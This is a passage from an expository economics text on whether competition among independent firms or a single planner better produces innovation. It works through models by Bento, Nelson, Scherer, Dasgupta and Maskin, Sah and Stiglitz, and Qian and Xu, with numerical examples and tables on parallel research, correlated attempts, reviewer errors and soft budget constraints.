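If $\lambda = 2$, the average draw is 1 however many firms enter, but the expected best draw rises from 1.33 with two firms to 1.6 with four. Extra firms also reduce the winner's margin, because the runner-up's draw is likely to be closer to the winner's. The winner's cost averages 50 percent of its price with two firms and 75 percent with four.

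In the fuller version, each firm chooses how much research to do. If a firm does an amount *r*, its draw comes from the range between 0 and $r^\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, so each further unit of research widens the range by less. Thinner margins can now discourage research. Suppose each firm does less research when the number of firms rises from two to four, and the top of the range falls from 2 to 1.8. The average draw falls from 1 to 0.9, but the expected best draw rises from 1.33 to 1.44. Bento finds the same pattern in the solved model, where research per firm first rises and then falls as entry becomes cheaper, while the industry's growth rises throughout.

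These results hold when industries differ in the cost of introducing an innovation, such as safety testing, staff training or marketing. If industries differ instead in how productive research is, the relationship reverses and less competitive industries grow faster. The rise and fall in research per firm also disappears when $\theta$ is above about 0.6. In the model, firms cannot return to last year's process, even if every new one turns out worse.

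Bento compares the model with two patterns in British data. Among 670 manufacturing firms in the 1970s and 1980s, lower profit margins were associated with faster productivity growth. Among roughly 300 companies listed in London, patents per firm, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The model produces both patterns, but other mechanisms, such as pressure on managers to cut waste, might also produce them, and the data do not show how many independent ideas each industry tried.

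The model also includes a social planner, who chooses the number of attempts for everyone's benefit. In the simple version, at any plausible entry cost, the planner would pay for more attempts than the market makes. The market makes too many only at very high costs, because each new entrant ignores the profit it takes from the others. This is a problem for anyone who uses the model to argue against central direction. Growth rises with the number of independent draws, and a single owner who could make the same number would do just as well.

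The model assumes that the draws are independent. The Mises Institute's *Competition Is a Discovery Procedure*, a commentary from an organization that promotes free-market economics, warns against inferring independence from the number of firms. It adds that projects within one corporation answer to the same hierarchy, which may screen out an idea before any customer sees it. It also finds the model only partly faithful to Hayek, because Bento's firms draw from a range that everybody knows, whereas Hayek's stronger claim concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of.

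Lowering the cost of entry is only one way to change competition. The published version of Bento's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2014) again finds that competition and industry growth rise together, but it also finds that antitrust policy reduces growth. By contrast, Guthmann and Rahman's *Competition Policy in Light of Innovation* (2025), whose model includes duplicated research and cost savings from mergers, estimates that an antitrust authority has a very large social value, mainly because it encourages growth through innovation. *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation*, by Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, presents a model in which a merger can make a first breakthrough more likely and bring it forward. Mergers are more desirable in that model when research outcomes are highly uncertain, so uncertainty does not automatically favour more firms.

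### Witt's objection

A search with unpredictable results will also cause unpredictable harms. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues that Hayek missed this because he left technology out of his account. Witt distinguishes situational knowledge, such as which plans will work at current prices, from technological knowledge about new products and methods. Competition generates both, but technological knowledge has side effects.

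Some of the losses from innovation fall on competitors and their workers, whose skills and equipment lose value. Witt accepts that the economy as a whole usually gains more than they lose, but the losers may not share in the gains for many years. Nobody can buy private insurance against someone else's future invention, and Witt suggests that this is partly why voters support unemployment benefits and similar transfers. Hayek mostly treated such transfers as attempts by particular groups to protect their position.

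Other harms fall on people with no part in the market. Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap and useful in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hair spray. They had been in wide use for years before scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. The usual remedies are to tax a harmful activity, sell permits for it or ban it, but a government cannot do any of these until it knows about the harm. Witt sees a dilemma for liberals such as Hayek, who value both the inventor's freedom to act and other people's protection from damage. Nobody can weigh the two in advance, so Witt leaves the choice to voters and their attitudes to risk.

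A defender of Hayek could answer that, by the lecture's own standard, markets should be compared with real alternatives. A planning ministry in the 1930s would have known no more about the ozone layer than the manufacturers did, and might well have approved the same chemicals. The harm came from ignorance, which central planning does not remove. Banning every product with unknown effects would also have blocked the useful ones.

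This reply works against the claim that a planner would have foreseen the damage, but it is a weaker defense of what happens after a product is introduced. Competition among independent firms can help to find new products, but profit determines which ones succeed, and profit leaves out harm to outsiders. Competition can therefore spread a harmful product quickly and go on rewarding it after the harm is known. Someone still has to make firms account for the harm, as governments did when they phased out chlorofluorocarbons through the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. A planner could also introduce a new chemical slowly and watch for damage, while a firm racing its competitors can rarely wait.

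### What would make competition redundant

The case for competition rests on four premises about the people searching for innovations. A single agent could make rivals unnecessary only if none of these premises applied to it.

| Premise | How competition helps | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is dispersed | People act on facts they could not have reported | Access to those facts, including unspoken skills, while they are still current |
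| Nobody can list the options | Outsiders try things that no plan included | A way to generate the options that outsiders would have found |
| Judgment is fallible | People can act on ideas that others reject, and losses expose mistakes | Very few errors, or projects that do not all share them |
| Incentives are weak | Large prizes reward risk, and rivals punish firms that stand still | A drive to improve that needs neither prizes nor threats |

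Some of these premises can fail while others still hold. A unified agent that cared only about better results might not need a prize to motivate it, and it might also gather most of the facts that people already know. Neither its motivation nor its knowledge would help it find options that nobody has listed, and it would have no complete list to check its search against. Fallible judgment is nearly as hard to remove, because an agent that relies on its own judgment to find its errors may miss the same ones each time.

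If all four were removed, rivals would be unnecessary, but many trials might still be needed. In Bento's model, a planner who knows the exact odds, has no competitors and wants only what is best for consumers still pays for many attempts, because nobody can tell beforehand which will turn out best.

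## When does it pay to make several independent attempts at once?

A planner who is willing to pay for many attempts can run them all at the same time, or wait for the result of each before paying for the next. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied this choice in the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when nobody knew which approach was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

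### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson illustrated the argument in 1961 with an example that Scherer (2011) retells and corrects in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the tests show that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

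With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars and the expected time in months are

$$10 + 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 100 = 90, \qquad 20 + 0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 50 = 58.$$

With two prototypes at once, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the figures become

$$20 + 0.64 \times 50 + 0.36 \times 100 = 88, \qquad 20 + 0.64 \times 20 + 0.36 \times 50 = 50.8.$$

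A second prototype makes the project both faster and cheaper. It costs $10 million but lowers the chance of having to finish a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36, which saves $12 million on average. A third prototype saves only another $7.2 million, less than it costs, but it shortens the project further. If each month of delay costs the Air Force the equivalent of $1 million, as Nelson supposed, three prototypes are best.

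These figures assume that the two designs succeed or fail independently. If both relied on the same untested engine and always turned out good or bad together, the second prototype would add $10 million and save nothing. Even with a much weaker correlation, anything above about 0.17, two prototypes cost more than one, although they still save time.

### Trying designs in sequence

Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, finish that design if it is good, and build a second only if it is poor. Suppose it allows up to three prototypes this way and finishes the third design whatever the tests show. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than with any number of prototypes built at once, because the Air Force often does not have to build the later ones. The expected time rises to 65.7 months.

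| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Parallel search therefore mainly saves time. Building two prototypes at once is better than the three-step sequence only if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5 million. Scherer thinks the cost of delay should be measured by the benefits the finished project would have produced in the meantime, so the more valuable the result, the stronger the case for parallel work.

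The number of attempts also depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Let a success be worth *B*, let each attempt cost *M*, and let each succeed independently with probability *p*. One success is enough. Running *N* attempts at once then has an expected profit of

$$B\left[1-(1-p)^N\right] - NM.$$

One more attempt helps only if the other *N* all fail, so it is worth adding as long as

$$B\,p\,(1-p)^N > M.$$

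In one of Scherer's cases, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. At a 6 percent discount rate, that income is worth about $296,000 today. The best number of simultaneous attempts is 108, which together have a 66 percent chance of producing a success. The best number would be 177 if the income were twice as large, or 19 if instead each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success. Lower odds raise the best number only up to a point, because eventually even the first attempt loses money. At a 1 percent chance, this happens if a success is worth less than $100,000.

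Running attempts in successive batches works better than running them all at once. In the same case, a planner could schedule 174 attempts over two years and cancel the second half if the first half produced a success. Scherer found this substantially more profitable than a single round, but going from two rounds to three or four added little. Starting with small batches also lowers the expected cost, because the largest batches come last and are the least likely to be needed. With a 5 percent chance of success per attempt and a target of 95 percent overall, the cheapest schedule over six periods was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 attempts. DuPont's search for nylon instead narrowed over time, because later work on each candidate costs more. In 1934 its chemists made 81 related compounds and took five into further experiments.

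All these calculations assume that people learn nothing from a failure about what to try next. If they do learn something, the case for working in sequence is much stronger. Suppose a dial has 100 settings, only one is right, and each test shows whether a setting is too high or too low. Someone testing in sequence can always identify the right setting in six tests, but someone who must start every test at once needs 50. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, modelled this trade-off for product designers and concluded that the best mix depends on what tests cost and how much the designers already know.

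Teams working in parallel can also learn from one another, which Scherer counts as an advantage of the approach. But teams that share findings may start to share assumptions too, which would make their attempts less independent.

### The best of many attempts

In Scherer's calculation, an attempt either succeeds or fails. But often every attempt produces something usable, and only the quality of the best one matters. The gain from making several attempts then depends on how much they vary in quality and how similar they are to one another.

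Suppose the value of each attempt follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation *s*, and that any two attempts have correlation *c*. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) includes a short proof that splits each value into a shared part and a private part. Adapted to this case, the split is

$$V_i = \mu + s\left(\sqrt{c}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-c}\,Z_i\right),$$

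where $Z_0$ and all the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part, $Z_0$, might reflect a theory that every team believes. It is the same for every attempt, so choosing the best attempt cannot improve it, and its average is zero. Choosing works only on the private parts. The expected value of the best attempt is therefore

$$E[\max V_i] = \mu + s\sqrt{1-c}\;m(N),$$

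where *m(N)* is the expected largest of *N* independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to get results for correlated draws from those for independent ones.

There is no simple exact formula for *m(N)*, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100, so making 100 attempts instead of ten less than doubles the gain. If a chemist's catalysts give an average yield of 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten independent catalysts should yield about 65 percent, and the best of 100 about 75 percent. If the catalysts' yields have a correlation of 0.75, these figures fall to about 58 and 63 percent.

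| Correlation between attempts | Gain from the best of 10, in units of *s* | Gain from the best of 100, in units of *s* | Independent attempts worth about the same as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 3 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the square root of 1 − *c* is one half, so 100 attempts bring a gain of 1.25*s*, slightly less than the 1.27*s* from six independent attempts. Adding more attempts does little to make up for the correlation. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) puts *m(N)* at about 4.87 for a million draws, so a million attempts with a correlation of 0.75 bring only about as much gain as 80 independent ones.

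Making attempts less alike can be a better use of money than adding more. If ten attempts have a correlation of 0.75, reducing it to 0.5 helps as much as increasing the number of attempts to about 42. Correlation also makes the outcome less predictable, because a mistake in the part the attempts share makes all of them worse. The standard deviation of the best of 100 attempts is about 0.43*s* when they are independent and 0.89*s* when their correlation is 0.75.

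The formula also assumes that the evaluator can identify the best attempt. If the attempts are independent but their test scores correlate at only 0.5 with their true values, choosing the top scorer brings half the gain that a perfect evaluator would.

### When a few successes earn most of the money

Profits are distributed very unevenly across innovations. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of total profits in the samples he and others studied. Extra attempts are worth more when profits are this uneven, because each one is another chance at a very large profit.

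Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large outcomes, uses a tail index to measure how common very large values are. de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, use the result that if the tail index is $\gamma$, looking at *a* times as many candidates multiplies the expected value of the best by about $a^\gamma$. They estimated an index of about 0.4 for the returns on initial public offerings. At that index, looking at ten times as many candidates multiplies the expected value of the best by about 2.5. The normal distribution has an index of zero, and the expected value of its best draw grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of draws. In Bento's model, where no draw can exceed a fixed maximum, going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best by only 9 percent.

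De Treville and her co-authors applied the result to a European venture-capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years. The firm judged about 766 worth a full evaluation, evaluated about 700, and invested in 35. It turned away the other 66 because its staff were too busy. With an index of 0.4, evaluating those 66 would have raised the expected value of the 35 investments by about 3.5 percent. On an average venture portfolio of $151 million, that is roughly $5 million, more than enough to pay for the extra staff. The estimate assumes that the 66 proposals were as promising as those the firm evaluated. Its index also comes from companies that did well enough to sell shares to the public, which may not be typical of the proposals a venture capitalist sees.

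The tail also affects how many more tests a planner should run when tests become cheaper. In a model by Ely Dahan and Haim Mendelson that de Treville and colleagues summarize, the best number of tests when the index is zero is *b*/*k*, where *b* measures how widely payoffs vary and *k* is the cost of a test. If the cost halves, the planner should run twice as many tests and spend the same total amount. With an index of 0.4, the planner should respond to the same cut by running about 3.2 times as many tests and spending about 60 percent more.

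Scherer tested the effect of uneven payoffs with a simulated dartboard of 100 cells. Most cells held small payoffs, and a few held very large ones. Each throw was equally likely to hit any cell, which makes this blind variation in the strict sense. Repeat hits on a cell earned nothing. Across 40 boards, the mean payoff per cell was $7,032, while the largest payoff on a board averaged $334,532.

If each throw cost $6,000, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts on average, one at each cell worth more than that. A blind player did best with 50 throws, earning an average profit of $149,829, so blind search can still be profitable when the largest prizes are big enough. The results were erratic, with another peak at 20 throws, because a few lucky hits made a large difference. Scherer warns that if one organization favours certain approaches, its throws will land on the same cells more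 often and earn less.

Anyone using these results has to estimate the tail, the part of the distribution with the fewest observations. A distribution can fit ordinary outcomes well and still badly underestimate the rare ones. Under deep uncertainty, a planner may have no reliable figure for the tail, the correlation or the odds.

### Evidence from programming contests

When different people make the attempts, adding more people can change how hard each one tries. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured this effect at TopCoder, which runs online programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder split the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room in a division got the same problems, but people competed mainly against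 others in their own room.

Room sizes varied partly because some people who signed up did not appear. These people had not seen the problems or their opponents, so their absence was close to random. Boudreau and his co-authors could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem, adjusting for the competitors' past ratings. They had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems, and nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people.

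Each additional competitor in a room lowered the average score by 4.63 points, compared with an overall average of about 283, probably because people try less hard when they have less chance of winning. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The extra chance of an outstanding solution roughly offset the loss of effort.

The results differed by type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and usually had a standard solution method. The others combined fields. In one, competitors had to calculate the probability of scoring in a basketball game, which drew on geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 produced a program that passed the tests, and one competitor wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently". Boudreau and colleagues treated problems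 that combined fields as more uncertain, and scores on them did vary more.

| Effect of one more competitor | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one field | −8.07 | −5.46 |
| Problems combining fields | −2.32 | +2.19 |

Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the top score by about 27 points (5.46 per added competitor) on a problem with a standard method, and raise it by about 11 (2.19 per added competitor) on one that combined fields. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the gain is less certain than the loss because it is small compared with its margin of error.

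This is good evidence that uncertainty raises the value of extra attempts, because the same problem went to many groups whose size varied partly by accident. But the evidence comes from short puzzles that professional designers knew to be solvable, and the study had no direct measure of effort. It also cannot show what happens when a field grows from one competitor to five, or when firms rather than individuals decide how much to invest.

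### Who has to make the attempts

The mathematics favours several independent attempts when success is valuable, the odds are uncertain, and waiting is costly, regardless of who makes them. Scherer notes that a single firm or government agency can run parallel projects, as the US government did in the Manhattan Project, and that a market can do so through many firms. But a market doesn't automatically produce the right number of attempts. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which competing firms can duplicate too much research, even though uncertainty justifies some duplication. Scherer notes that firms may also make too few attempts, because much of the benefit of an innovation goes to other people.

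Ownership matters because it affects the quantities in the formulas. Rivalry can reduce effort, as it did at TopCoder, and a single owner can raise the correlation between projects by applying the same judgment to all of them. Researchers can sometimes measure that correlation, for instance between AI models, but a planner at the frontier of knowledge usually has to guess it.

Suppose a planner has 100 projects whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, and seven independent firms have one project each, with outcomes drawn from the same distribution. On average, the best of the seven will be better than the best of the 100. If the planner reduced the correlation to 0.5, it would take about 16 independent firms to match the planner's best project.

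## Do competing firms choose projects better than a single planner?

The advantage of having many independent firms depends on whether they choose different projects. Economic models reach different conclusions about whether firms or a planner choose better. Rivals who all want to win tend to pick projects that are too alike, which favours a planner. When reviewers make mistakes, either system can do better, depending on the gain from a success and the loss from a failure. Competing funders are better at stopping failing projects.

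### Rivals who want to win

Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) accept that some of this duplication is worthwhile, because nobody knows which project will succeed. They ask whether competitors duplicate one another's work too much.

In their model, two firms each choose a research project, and the projects produce results of quality $x_1$ and $x_2$. Society uses only the better result, since a factory has no use for the second-best way of making something. Before research costs, its payoff is therefore

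$$\max(x_1, x_2).$$

The firm with the better result receives all of this value and the other receives nothing. Patents work roughly like this, and so does scientific credit, which goes to whoever is first. Which firm wins matters to the firms but makes no difference to society.

Suppose a solution is worth $100 million, and an established approach has a 50 percent chance of finding it. An alternative has a 30 percent chance, costs the same, and succeeds or fails independently of the first. If two firms both use the established approach, they succeed or fail together and split the prize if they succeed.

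| | Firm A's expected reward ($ million) | Firm B's expected reward ($ million) | Society's expected payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the established approach | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Firm A switches to the alternative | 22.5 | 42.5 | 65 |

If firm A switches, society gains $15 million but A loses $2.5 million, so A stays where it is. The benefit of switching would go to B, which would win alone more often. Economists call an effect on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. A would switch only if the alternative had more than a one-in-three chance of success, while society would gain at any chance above zero.

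Dasgupta and Maskin prove that rivals choose overly similar projects under more general conditions, including cases where results vary continuously in quality. They call the conclusion tentative but apply it to their own profession, saying that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

Competition can also lead firms to take too much risk. Suppose firm B's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and firm A can choose either the same range or a range from 3 to 6. Both ranges average 4.5. The wider range raises the expected quality of the best result by 0.22, so some risk-taking benefits society too. But it raises A's expected reward by 0.28 and lowers B's by 0.06. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, A would still choose it, and society would be slightly worse off.

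The proof of this result requires $f(x)$, the probability density of quality *x*, to fall more slowly than $1/x$ as quality rises. Where a few innovations earn most of the money, the density usually falls faster than $1/x$ at the highest qualities, and firms may take too little risk instead.

Rivals also spend too much on speed. If one firm has invested heavily and will probably finish soon, heavy investment by a second firm adds little for society, but it might let the second firm win the race. Dasgupta and Maskin do not conclude that markets spend too much on research overall, because some of the distortions they find work in opposite directions.

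To isolate the effect of the reward, the model has a fixed number of firms, nobody minds risk, and the winner collects the full value of the result to society. Everyone knows the odds for each project and how closely the projects are correlated. A planner who knows all this and can assign both projects will always do at least as well as two firms choosing for themselves, so the model's contribution is to show which way the firms' choices go wrong. Under deep uncertainty, a real planner would not know the odds or the correlations.

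Changing the reward would also solve the problem, without a planner to assign projects. The social payoff can be written as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0),$$

so firm 1 adds only the margin by which it beats firm 2. If its reward equalled that margin, its interests would match society's. In the example with the $100 million prize, firm A would expect nothing from copying B and $15 million from switching, which is exactly what society gains. Price competition does something similar when the winner can charge no more than the runner-up's costs, as in Bento's model. But anyone setting such a reward needs to know how well the runner-up did. In science, Dasgupta and Maskin note, it is often impossible to find out afterwards how far behind the losers were.

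### Reviewers who make mistakes

The planner in that model never misjudges the odds. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assume instead that everyone who judges projects makes errors, and ask how different organizations combine those errors. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects independently, and either can accept a project on its own. In a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it likes to a higher office, and both must accept a project for it to go ahead.

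Let *p* be the probability that one reviewer accepts a given project. In a polyarchy, the project gets a second chance if the first firm rejects it, so the probability that someone accepts it is

$$p + (1-p)p = p(2-p).$$

In a hierarchy, the probability is $p^2$. Suppose each reviewer accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and that one project in ten is good.

| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Accepted out of 100 (10 good, 90 bad) |
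|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy | 96% | 51% | 9.6 good, 45.9 bad |
| Hierarchy | 64% | 9% | 6.4 good, 8.1 bad |

The polyarchy accepts 3.2 more good projects than the hierarchy, and 37.8 more bad ones. It therefore does better only if a good project earns at least 11.8 times what a bad one loses. More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of projects that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one. If reviewers accept good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$, a polyarchy is better when

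$$\alpha\,G\,p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha)\,L\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, explain this condition in terms of split decisions. Both systems accept projects that both reviewers like and reject projects that neither likes. When the reviewers disagree, a polyarchy accepts the project and a hierarchy rejects it. In the example, about one in 13 of these disputed projects is good. Accepting them all makes sense for an investor who can lose only the stake and might earn it back a hundred times over, but much less sense for someone choosing bridge designs.

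These figures hold the reviewers' standards fixed, but reviewers who know what system they work in will adjust their standards. A firm in a polyarchy knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it has reason to be stricter. Sah and Stiglitz worked out a case in which reviewers choose their own standards and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. The polyarchy then earns more than a hierarchy whenever fewer than half the projects are good. With the fixed standards in the table, a hierarchy would earn much more than a polyarchy for the same gains and losses.

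An example shows why a high standard suits a polyarchy. Suppose a standard strict enough to keep out every bad project lets through half the good ones. Two independent firms using it will accept 75 percent of the good projects between them. A two-level hierarchy using it will accept only 25 percent, and to accept more it has to relax its standard and let in some bad projects.

The firms' standards may still not be best for the economy. Each firm's rejections change the mix of projects that reaches the other, and neither firm considers this. A planner who set the standards for both firms would do at least as well, and might do better.

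The difference between the two systems matters less as reviewers' judgment improves. The systems' acceptance rates differ by $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when reviewers are always right. If reviewers accepted 99 percent of good projects and 1 percent of bad ones, the rates would differ by only about two percentage points for each kind.

A planner can also combine fallible reviewers. Suppose it sets up two committees of two reviewers each, where a committee approves a project only if both members do, and accepts any project that either committee approves. With the reviewers from the table, this arrangement accepts 87 percent of good projects and 17 percent of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. If the planner replaces each reviewer with a group of four like this, then does so again, the resulting 64 reviewers accept 98.7 percent of good projects and 0.7 percent of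 bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers can bring screening as close to perfect as anyone wants, so the only obstacle is cost.

But this works only if the reviewers make their errors independently. If all 64 make the same errors, they will accept 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, just as one reviewer would. The planner in this model needs reviewers who judge independently, but they don't have to work for separately owned firms.

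### Funders who cannot stop

Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy whose offices can accept projects on their own is equivalent to a polyarchy only if the head office firmly commits to staying out. If the head office has the right to intervene, they argue, it will also be expected to do so when things go wrong.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in socialist economies, where state firms expected the government to cover their losses. He called it the soft budget constraint. In economic models, the term refers to the expectation that backers will refinance a failing project because they cannot commit to stopping it.

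*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how this can happen even when the backer cares only about profit. Suppose a bank lends $1 million to a project without knowing whether it will be quick or slow. A quick project repays $1.3 million after a year. A slow one repays nothing unless the bank lends another $1 million, in which case it returns $1.5 million, net of supervision costs. The bank then loses $0.5 million overall, so it would never knowingly start a slow project.

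Once the bank has spent the first million, however, it loses $1 million if it stops and only $0.5 million if it continues, so it continues. Entrepreneurs with slow projects benefit from finishing them and can predict what the bank will do, so they apply for loans.

Now suppose no bank has more than $1 million. To finish a slow project, the first bank has to bring in a second and give it a share of the return. The first bank then gains less from supervising the project carefully, and the second can't check how carefully the first supervised it. If the project's return falls to $0.9 million as a result, no bank will lend the second million. An entrepreneur who would be worse off with an unfinished project than with none will no longer apply for a loan.

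The small banks are stricter than the large one because they have less money and cannot easily share information. They are no better at judging projects. A central funder that wanted to maximize everyone's welfare would be even more lenient than a profit-seeking one, because it would also count the entrepreneur's benefit from finishing the project.

However, splitting the money among small banks makes it harder to finance excellent projects that are also slow. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, an economy can settle into a pattern in which banks stay small and good entrepreneurs choose quick, moderately profitable projects because they expect no further funding. It can also settle into a pattern in which large banks finance slow, very profitable projects, which earn enough to cover the losses on poor ones. Everyone can be better off under the second pattern, even though the budget constraint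 is soft.

Even funders with plenty of money can make themselves stricter by sharing a project. *Soft budget constraint and the optimal choices of research and development projects* (Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu, 1998) applied this idea to research, and *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a new gene-therapy heart drug. A drug company knows how strong demand will be, and a venture capitalist knows what the drug will cost to make. If the project runs into trouble, they can rescue it by mixing in older technology or targeting fewer diseases.

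In one version of the example, a rescue costs 109 units and brings in 110 if the partners choose the right plan, or 80 if they choose the wrong one. They must combine what they know to find the right plan, but each has a reason to misreport it, because the best plan overall may not pay that partner the most. If they choose at random and are right 70 percent of the time, they can expect only 101, so they abandon the project. A sole owner who knew both facts would choose correctly and go ahead.

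The drug industry offers some support for this theory. Guo and colleagues report that companies that developed at least one drug with a new type of molecule averaged more than 26 research alliances with outside firms, while companies that developed none averaged six. This is only a correlation, and the more successful companies may do more research of every kind. A later version of the study, *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, argues that companies should keep fairly predictable projects in-house and share the most uncertain ones.

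### Why the loss grows when knowledge is poor

A funder that can't stop bad projects has a strong reason to keep them from starting. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that centralized economies therefore rely on committees and expert reviews before a project begins. These reviews take time and reject some promising ideas. The model, which Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out step by step, can be followed with invented numbers:

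1. Research costs $10 million. Nobody knows at the start whether the project will be cheap or expensive to complete.
2. After the research, the innovator knows which it is, but the funder does not. Development costs another $40 million.
3. A cheap project is now complete and worth $70 million on average, allowing for the chance that it fails.
4. An expensive project needs a further $50 million before it is worth the same $70 million.

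A cheap project makes $20 million. An expensive one loses $30 million if the funder finances it to completion, but only $10 million if the innovator gives up after the research. A single funder that has already spent $50 million will pay another $50 million to get $70 million. An innovator who wants to finish the project can count on this money and so says nothing after the research. If there are several funders and they will refuse the last payment, an innovator with an expensive project does better to quit after the research.

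For the single funder, a project is therefore worth starting only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of being cheap. Funders who can stop a project need only a one-in-three chance, so a project with even odds is worth starting for them but not for the single funder.

The size of the loss depends on how accurate the advance reviews are. The table shows total profit, before review costs, from 100 possible projects, half of them cheap.

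| Share of projects the advance review judges correctly | Single funder that cannot stop ($ million) | Funders who can stop ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 750 | 850 | 100 |
| 80% | 500 | 700 | 200 |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 | 500 | 500 |

With perfect foresight, the single funder loses nothing by being unable to stop projects, because no expensive project starts. As the review gets worse, more expensive projects get funded, and each costs the single funder $30 million instead of $10 million. When the review is no better than chance, the single funder does best to fund nothing, which means rejecting all 50 cheap projects. The others ignore the review, fund everything, and drop projects based on what they learn from the research.

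The table also shows why the single funder relies more on reviews. A review that is right 80 percent of the time is worth $500 million to the single funder and $200 million to funders who can stop. If the review costs $300 million, only the single funder will pay for it, and that funder will then wrongly reject ten of the 50 cheap projects.

The gap also widens when early research is cheap. If the research stage costs $5 million instead of $10 million and nobody can tell the projects apart in advance, the difference doubles to $1 billion. Funders who can stop a project pay only for the research on most of their failures, so cheaper research helps them more than it helps the single funder, who still has to expect the later costs.

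The problem also discourages parallel search, because a funder that starts ten projects may have to finish several poor ones. Qian and Xu (1992) made an earlier version of the argument in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*. They recognize that markets waste money by duplicating research, but find that markets' ability to drop bad projects may make up for it. They use the theory to explain why centralized economies did so badly in computing, but not in nuclear and aerospace. In aerospace, according to Maskin and Xu, engineers understood the relevant physics from the start.

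### Intelligence and commitment

A more capable planner could review projects better in advance, but its reviews would improve least where nobody yet has the relevant knowledge. Greater ability can also make the commitment problem worse. In the bank example, a funder that can get only $0.9 million out of a slow project will stop funding it, while a funder that supervises better and can get $1.5 million will keep funding it and so attract more bad applicants. The problem disappears only if the funder can get more than $2 million, because slow projects are then worth starting.

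The models also leave out some ways of making a commitment. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, points out that a central bank with a reputation for toughness might deter bad projects. The models assume, without explanation, that reputation and similar devices fail. A planner that valued its reputation could accept a loss on one project to discourage many others, but it would have to do so even when everyone could see that a rescue would pay.

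A planner might not need such a commitment if the people or units doing the research shared its goal. In Qian and Xu's model, the problem arises because the innovator hides bad news in order to finish the project. An innovator who shared the planner's goal would report an expensive project right after the research stage. In the numerical example, finishing it would cost another $90 million and produce only $70 million, so the planner would stop.

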